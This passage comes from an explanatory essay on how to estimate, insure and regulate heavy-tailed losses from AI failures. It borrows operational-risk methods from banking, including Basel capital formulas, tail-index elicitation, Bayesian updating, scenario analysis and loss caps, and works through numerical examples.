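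Shevchenko (2008) warns of the opposite error in *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty*. A bank that relies only on its best-fitting values may hold much too little capital, as in the simulation by Luo and colleagues. Shevchenko simulated ten lognormal losses a year with a σ of 2, for which the true 99.9 percent quantile of annual loss is about 4,900. The table shows the estimates for one simulated history.

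| Years of data | Losses | Best-fitting values only | Allowing for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 | 800 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 101 | 2,400 | 3,800 |
| 40 | 391 | 3,700 | 4,100 |
| 400 | 4,003 | 4,900 | 4,900 |

Opdyke compares the average of many estimates with the true quantile, while Shevchenko wants an amount that losses will exceed only once in a thousand years, given that nobody knows the true curve. For example, an analyst might think σ is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.6, and want to set aside an amount that a single failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding. Using σ = 1.4 gives $1.8 billion, but the actual chance of exceeding that amount is nearly three times as high, because the chance rises far more if σ is 1.6 than it falls if σ is 1.2. The analyst needs $2.9 billion.

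The upward bias therefore gives little reassurance to somebody using an expert's interval. It arises when errors in σ are as likely to be too high as too low, but experts' ranges are usually too narrow, which makes σ too low. Even with balanced errors, Opdyke notes that the median estimate stays at the true value, so half of all estimates would still be too low. The bias is a better argument against replacing the lognormal with a power law fitted to a few dozen losses, because the average estimate from such a fit can be far too high.

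### The end of banks' own models

By the mid-2010s, many specialists thought that banks' models gave unreliable results. In *Bank capital for operational risk* (2015), Ames, Schuermann and Scott argued that small changes in the data changed the output dramatically. They wanted regulators to set fixed values for the most important parameters, loosen the link between model output and required capital, and give banks credit for buying insurance. They also wrote that the rules should be simpler and more standardised until people understood operational risk better.

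In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abandoning the approach that let banks use their own models, and in December 2017 it published a single standardised measure for every bank. Giliberto (2025) gives the reasons in *Operational Risk*. Capital had not covered banks' operational losses in the financial crisis, and the nature of those losses had shown that internal models predicted poorly. Banks also modelled the risk in so many different ways that nobody could compare their results. The older standardised methods had not been sensitive enough to risk.

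The new measure starts with a business indicator, a figure for the bank's size that combines income from interest, services and trading. The basic requirement is 12 percent of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15 percent of the next €29 billion and 18 percent of the rest. For medium and large banks, the Basel standard then multiplies this by

ln( e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8 )

where BIC is the basic requirement and LC is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over the past ten years. A bank with an indicator of €10 billion has a basic requirement of €1.47 billion. If its losses average €98 million a year, the multiplier is 1. One additional loss of €2 billion during the decade would raise the multiplier to 1.42 and the requirement to about €2.1 billion. The logarithm damps the effect of extreme losses, which a fitted Pareto would have magnified.

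The formula has no severity curve or 99.9 percent quantile. Opdyke reported that specialists in operational risk measurement criticised the proposal "strongly and universally", partly because it responds less to each bank's own risks. Chen and Cosslett objected to using income as a stand-in for risk, and developed a more flexible curve that they hoped would let banks keep modelling. Giliberto noted that the new approach is backward-looking, rewarding banks for a good record instead of assessing what could happen next.

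The European Union has applied the single measure since 1 January 2025, so its banks are now in their second year without modelled capital for operational risk. The loss distribution approach is still used elsewhere. Opdyke mentions insurance, catastrophe models and some models of credit risk, which are closer to the problem of AI losses than bank regulation is.

### Reserves, insurance and liability caps for AI

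A company that relied on the lognormal in the running example would set aside $2.1 billion and expect to need more only once in 1,000 years. It would need more than that about once in 150 years if α is 1.5, and about once in 35 years if α is 1.

Saving over time may not build a fund large enough to cover a rare loss. Böcker and Klüppelberg show that, for Pareto-distributed losses with tail index α, the far quantile of losses over t years is t^(1/α) times the quantile for one year. Over ten years, the quantile grows 4.6-fold for an α of 1.5, tenfold for an α of 1 and 27-fold for an α of 0.7. A fund that receives the same contribution every year grows at most tenfold over that period, before interest, so when α is below 1 it falls further behind the quantile the longer it runs.

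Insurers can protect themselves by limiting what they pay for each failure. With ten independent failures a year and a limit of $100 million on each, the worst year in a thousand costs the insurer roughly $0.6 billion, whatever the tail looks like above $100 million. Insurers can therefore cover AI failures without knowing α, but their prices do not reflect the size of losses above the limit, which someone else has to bear.

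A liability cap has the same effect on an AI developer. The table shows how much of the average loss would fall on victims or taxpayers under a cap of $100 million per failure.

| Curve above $100 million | Share of the average loss above the cap |
|---|---|
| Lognormal | 21 percent |
| α = 1.5 | 32 percent |
| α = 1.2 | 54 percent |
| α = 1.1 | about 70 percent |

A legislator who used the lognormal would think the cap left four-fifths of the expected cost with the developer. If α is 1 or less, almost all of the expected cost would lie above the cap. Chen and colleagues show that a company with limited liability can prefer to concentrate its extreme risks, because it does not pay for losses beyond the point of bankruptcy.

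Limits per customer do not protect an insurer against a fault that many customers share. If a defect in one AI model caused 1,000 insured companies to lose $100 million each, the claims would total $100 billion, even if no policy paid more than its limit. The insurer would also need a limit on the total claims from any one event, because the number of victims per event can have a heavy tail, as Henderson and colleagues found for cyber claims.

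Insurers often pass such risks to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. Chen and colleagues find that companies already holding infinite-mean losses gain nothing by sharing them with one another, but that both sides can benefit if a more risk-tolerant outside party takes some of the losses. For the largest AI failures, that party might have to be a government.

A regulator could instead require AI developers to hold capital under a simple formula like the Basel one. The formula would be easy to check, but its size measure assumes that banks with similar income have similar exposure to operational losses. Two AI developers with the same revenue could differ greatly in the damage their systems might cause. The adjustment for past losses would not help either, because it needs ten years of records, which nobody has for AI agents.

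## Ways to estimate the tail separately

AI analysts cannot use ten years of recorded losses, as the Basel formula does. To get a figure for the worst failures, they can estimate the tail separately from ordinary losses, using further questions to experts, records of similar losses, detailed scenarios and a limit on the largest loss.

### More questions for the expert

The easiest improvement is to ask for the median. The lognormal has a median of $10 million, while a power law through both ends of the interval has a median of about $2.7 million, so an answer near $10 million rules out that power law.

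If the expert puts the median loss at $4 million, the analyst can fit a lognormal to the upper half of the range alone, from $4 million to $100 million. σ is then ln(100 / 4) / 1.645, or 1.96, and the 99.9 percent quantile is $1.7 billion, up from $756 million when the curve is fitted to the full range. The new curve puts too much probability on losses below $1 million, but this hardly matters for the tail.

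But the median doesn't constrain losses above $100 million, since a spliced curve can have the same median as the lognormal. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) gives an example in which an expert states a median and two quartiles (the 25 and 75 percent quantiles). A bell curve, a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, and a Cauchy distribution, whose tail is a power law with an α of 1, all fit these three figures. If the quartiles match those of a standard bell curve, the 99.9 percent quantiles are 3.1, 5.5 and 215, respectively. Asking for the 90 percent quantile as well would distinguish the Cauchy (2.1) from the bell curve (1.3), but would barely distinguish the t distribution (1.4) from it.

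To learn about the tail, the analyst has to ask about the tail. One good question is "Of the failures that cost more than $100 million, what share would cost more than $1 billion?" If the tail is a power law, the answer gives α directly:

α = −ln q / ln(T / u)

where u is the lower amount, T is the higher one and q is the expert's answer. Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory*, use this relation to turn bankers' opinions into tail indices (they write ξ for α).

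| Share of $100 million failures that pass $1 billion | α | 99.9 percent quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.0 | $707 million |
| 1 in 30 | 1.5 | $1.4 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0 | $5 billion |
| 1 in 5 | 0.7 | $27 billion |

The lognormal implies an answer of 1 in 100, but an expert who gave only the two ends of an interval had no chance to disagree with it.

The analyst could instead ask for the 99.9 percent quantile itself, but there is evidence for using fixed amounts. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) found that people did slightly but consistently better when they judged the probability of a fixed value than when they judged the value for a fixed probability. They were also a little faster, and most preferred this method.

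The other reason is that a small error in a tail probability can correspond to an unlimited error in the matching loss, as Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Probability Conflation*. If losses follow a power law with tail exponent α, a threefold error in the probability becomes a 3^(1/α)-fold error in the loss, which is 2.1-fold when α is 1.5 and 4.8-fold when α is 0.7.

The same paper contains the best argument against relying on such questions. The contribution that losses above an amount K make to the average loss is

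K × P(loss > K) + ∫ P(loss > x) dx, for x from K upwards

If one failure in 200 costs more than $1 billion, the first term is $5 million. The second is $10 million when α is 1.5, $50 million when α is 1.1, and infinite when α is 1. The second term also consists of exceedance probabilities, so each additional amount the expert judges determines more of it. Taleb and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that skill at forecasting the probability reveals nothing about the average. An analyst should ask about at least one more amount, such as the share of failures above $1 billion that would also pass $10 billion. Under a power law this share matches the previous answer, while under the lognormal it drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,250.

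A common objection is that experts cannot judge very small probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes how people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but overestimate them when asked about them. Asking about shares partly avoids the problem. Answers of 1 in 20, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10 multiply to 1 in 2,000, and the expert never has to think about a probability below 5 percent. But errors also multiply, so if two shares are each twice too high, the result is four times too high.

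Easier questions also don't give experts the experience they lack. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that experts often give invalid probabilities in fields with little background data or feedback on outcomes, and large AI failures offer little of either. The experts' answers are still useful, but an analyst should check them against loss records from elsewhere.

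### A tail index from similar losses

The analyst can keep the expert's interval for ordinary losses and add a power-law tail, with an index estimated from cyber incidents and other technological losses. An index between 0.7 and 1.5 puts the 99.9th percentile loss between $1.4 billion and $27 billion. A single figure would be easier to report but would hide the main uncertainty.

Cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model updates may be the best source for estimating the tail for now. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) treats them as the only basis for estimating a related quantity, the tendency of extreme losses to hit many customers of an AI service at once, because there have been too few AI catastrophes to estimate it directly.

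An analyst who borrows a tail index from a paper needs to check which exponent the paper reports. Mistaking Henderson and colleagues' density exponent of 1.74 for α would give a 99.9 percent quantile of $950 million instead of $20 billion, a larger error than the lognormal causes in most of the cases above.

An analyst who wants a single curve should average the probabilities that the different indices give, rather than the indices themselves. If α is 0.7 with a probability of one quarter, 1 with one half and 1.5 with one quarter, the combined 99.9 percent quantile is about $7 billion, compared with $5 billion for an α of 1. At the 99.99 percent quantile, the figures are about $130 billion and $50 billion. The gap widens because the heaviest tail accounts for a growing share of the risk further out.

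Records from one period may also be a poor guide to another. Henderson and colleagues used claims made between 2020 and 2024 to estimate that an event ten times larger than the MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, would happen about once in 28 years. A catalogue of past cyber catastrophes contains nine events that large in 28 years, assuming MOVEit cost $1 billion. But most of the losses in that catalogue date from 1998 to 2004, and only one event since 2005 was ten times as costly as the CrowdStrike failure.

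The most serious objection to a borrowed index is that it is a guess. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, would use a tail measure only where somebody can defend the loss distribution. Otherwise it asks for a "stressed loss", the cost of a stated severe but plausible scenario, with no probability attached. That is enough for a company checking whether it could survive a particular disaster, but an insurer setting a price or a legislator choosing a liability cap needs a probability.

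Using the lognormal also means guessing how steeply the tail falls, and no loss data support that guess for AI. A borrowed tail index at least comes from real losses, and other people can dispute the choice.

The tail index may also change with people's behaviour. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if people put little effort into controlling extreme risks. Using a value from today's cyber losses therefore means assuming that controls will stay roughly as they are.

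### Combining expert opinion with data

Operational risk researchers developed formal ways to combine a few recorded losses with outside information. Bühlmann and colleagues used credibility theory, a method that insurers had long used to set premiums for customers with short claims histories. For each type of loss, the estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (α from this type's own losses) + (1 − w) × (average α across types)

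w = (n − 2) / (n − 1 + (average α / τ)²)

Here n is the number of losses of this type and τ is the standard deviation of the true α across types. The weight on a type's own losses rises with both n and τ. Experts supply the relative differences between types, such as which has the heavier tail, and the data determine the overall level. The same method adjusts the bank's average towards the industry's.

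In an illustrative example, a bank has ten types of loss, each with ten losses above $1 million. The separate estimates of α range from 1.28 to 6.96. The weight w is 0.45, and after both adjustments the estimates range from 2.54 to 5.08. For the type with the heaviest tail, the loss size that one in a thousand losses exceeds drops from $221 million to $15 million. This removes a false alarm if one unlucky loss of $9 million made that type's estimate low, but it hides most of the danger if the type really is more dangerous.

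Bayesian methods do much the same with a full probability distribution for α. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what is known before any losses occur, and updates it as they arrive. Suppose the prior for AI failures is a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a 90 percent range of about 0.6 to 1.4, which carries as much weight as 16 recorded losses. After n losses above $100 million, the updated mean of α is

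(16 + n) / (16 + S)

where S is the sum of ln(loss / $100 million) over those losses. Suppose five such losses occur and S is 2.5. On their own they give an α of 2 and a 99.9 percent quantile of $707 million. Combined with the prior they give an α of 1.14. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty in α, the quantile is $4.4 billion, down from $8.4 billion before the five losses.

The method works with any number of losses, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI. Shevchenko adds that when a bank introduces a new control, an expert can adjust the updated distribution and use it as the next prior. That would suit AI companies, whose systems change every few months. The weakness is that the prior dominates for a long time. With ten serious failures a year, of which one in 20 costs more than $100 million, the recorded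 losses would take about 32 years to carry as much weight as the prior.

### Scenarios for the largest losses

Banks also had to analyse scenarios, and the French group BPCE tried to build a whole loss curve from its managers' answers. Guegan and Hassani (2011), in *A mathematical resurgence of risk management*, describe how BPCE asked its almost 250 operational risk managers for the largest loss that each type of event could cause in each line of business over a set period. Guegan and Hassani fitted the generalized extreme value distribution, the standard curve for maxima, to the answers.

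Some results were absurd, such as a ξ of 4.30 and a capital estimate of about 1.5 billion billion euros for internal fraud in payments. Guegan and Hassani attribute this to categories that mix different kinds of incident. Narrower categories usually lowered ξ, but one raised it from 0.03 to 3.0. The curve may also have reflected disagreement between managers as much as the risk itself.

Other results were plausible but low. For internal fraud in retail banking, the managers' answers gave €7.2 million, while the bank's loss records gave €190 million. Guegan and Hassani suggest that the gap may reveal a failure of fraud controls. The managers may also not have imagined losses that large. AI analysts cannot yet check their estimates against loss records in this way.

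*Dark Speculation* proposes a more structured method for AI, modelled on a US government survey of terrorism insurers. One scenario in the survey describes a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, including the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers must estimate what they would pay for property damage, lost business and injured workers. For AI, one group would write equally detailed scenarios, such as a chemical attack planned with an AI system's help. Underwriters would then estimate each scenario's probability and cost. The two groups would work independently and repeat the process.

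The method counters the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible. It can test a tail index but not produce one. Suppose underwriters accept three non-overlapping scenarios, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and a cost above $10 billion. The total chance of such a loss is then at least 3 in 1,000 per year. With ten serious failures a year, the example's lognormal puts that chance at 1 in 250,000, and a power-law tail reaches 3 in 1,000 only if its tail index α is 1.11 or less.

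Underwriters may well overestimate the risk from a vivid scenario, so a single scenario is weak evidence. The framework also assumes that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite, which requires an upper limit on losses if the tail index α is 1 or less.

### An upper limit on losses

Cirillo and Taleb developed their method for bank losses that appear to have an infinite mean but cannot exceed the value of the bank. It has four steps:

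1. Choose the largest possible loss, H, and the lowest loss in the tail, L.
2. Replace each loss Y with Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L)), which has no upper limit.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the transformed losses.
4. Reverse the transformation and calculate the mean, which is now finite.

The transformation hardly changes losses far below the limit. If H is $100 trillion and L is $100 million, a loss of $1 billion rises by about $5,000, while a loss of $50 trillion becomes $69 trillion. The recorded losses therefore give almost the same ξ with or without the transformation, and the limit matters only when the analyst extrapolates.

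The method was tested on 1,000 simulated losses with an α of 0.8 and a known limit. The true mean was 5,940, the sample average was 3,516, and the method's estimate was 5,922. When the method was applied to the estimates from 89 banks, lowering the assumed value of a bank from 100 billion to 50 billion left the 99 percent quantile for corporate finance almost unchanged but reduced the expected shortfall by 13 percent.

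The mean depends far more on the limit when α is low. The table gives the example's mean loss per failure, counting any loss above the limit as equal to the limit. The lognormal's mean is $27 million in every row.

| Largest possible loss | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $30 million | $44 million | $71 million |
| $1 trillion | $31 million | $67 million | $268 million |
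| $100 trillion | $31 million | $90 million | $1.1 billion |

With a limit of $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output, Cirillo and Taleb's smoother method gives $87 million for an α of 1 and about $950 million for an α of 0.7. The size of the limit therefore matters much more than exactly how it is applied.

When α is 1.5, the upper limit on losses barely affects the mean. When α is 0.7, raising the limit from $1 trillion to $100 trillion quadruples the mean, and no data can show which limit is right. The limit keeps the mean finite, but the analyst's choice of limit largely determines its value. The 99.9 percent quantile is less sensitive to the limit. Even a $10 billion limit would lower the quantile only when α is 0.7, where it is $27 billion, and not when α is 1 or 1.5.

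### A worked case

Suppose a company expects ten serious failures of its AI systems a year. Its expert gives an interval of $1 million to $100 million and a median of $10 million, so a lognormal fits the ordinary losses. The expert also thinks that one in ten failures that cost more than $100 million would cost more than $1 billion, which gives an α of 1. Records of similar losses suggest a range of 0.7 to 1.5. The table shows the chance, in a given year, of at least one failure that costs more than each amount.

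| Loss larger than | Lognormal | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 39 percent | 39 percent | 39 percent | 39 percent |
| $1 billion | 1 in 200 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 11 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 51 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 250 |

Only some decisions depend on the curve. The next table gives the annual value of four items, assuming no failure can cost more than $1 trillion.

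| Yearly value | Lognormal | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of the first $100 million of each failure | $209 million | $209 million | $209 million | $209 million |
| Insurance for the next $900 million of each failure | $55 million | $68 million | $115 million | $166 million |
| Preventing one failure in ten, of any size | $27 million | $31 million | $67 million | $268 million |
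| Restricting the systems so that no failure can exceed $10 billion | $14,000 | $9 million | $230 million | $2.0 billion |

The budget for ordinary losses is the same under every curve, so the company can set it without choosing a value for α. Whether insurance is worth buying does depend on the curve. A policy priced at $100 million a year would pay out more than that on average if α is 1 or 0.7, but less if α is 1.5 or the curve is lognormal, in which case the company would be paying extra for certainty.

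Which of the two safety measures is better depends on the assumed tail. If each cost $50 million a year and the company could afford only one, preventing one failure in ten would be better under the lognormal or an α of 1.5, although neither would pay for itself. With an α of 1, both would pay for themselves, and restricting the systems would be worth more than three times as much as preventing one failure in ten. An analyst who used only the lognormal would value the restriction at $14,000 and reject it.

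The choice of α could also change a regulator's decision. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators compare developers' risk estimates with tolerance levels fixed in advance. If the tolerance level were a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a loss above $10 billion, the company would pass with an α of 1.5 and fail with an α of 1. The available evidence cannot reliably distinguish those two values, so the regulator would have to decide who bears the burden of proof.

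Insurance is unlikely to cover the largest losses in the table. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that exclusions and per-claim limits leave the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. For losses above $1 billion, the company's main options are to restrict its systems or leave others to bear the cost.

A last objection is that a heavy enough tail can justify any expense. In his "Dismal Theorem", which Cirillo and Taleb summarise, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that when tails are extremely fat, the expected loss can be so large that ordinary cost-benefit analysis stops making sense. Assuming a limit on losses makes the calculation possible again, but somebody who wants a bigger safety budget can still justify one by assuming a higher limit or a lower α. Analysts should therefore publish both assumptions and show the result under several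 values of each.

Even a very heavy tail strengthens the case only for measures that affect the largest losses. A measure that prevented only failures costing less than $100 million would have the same value under all four curves.
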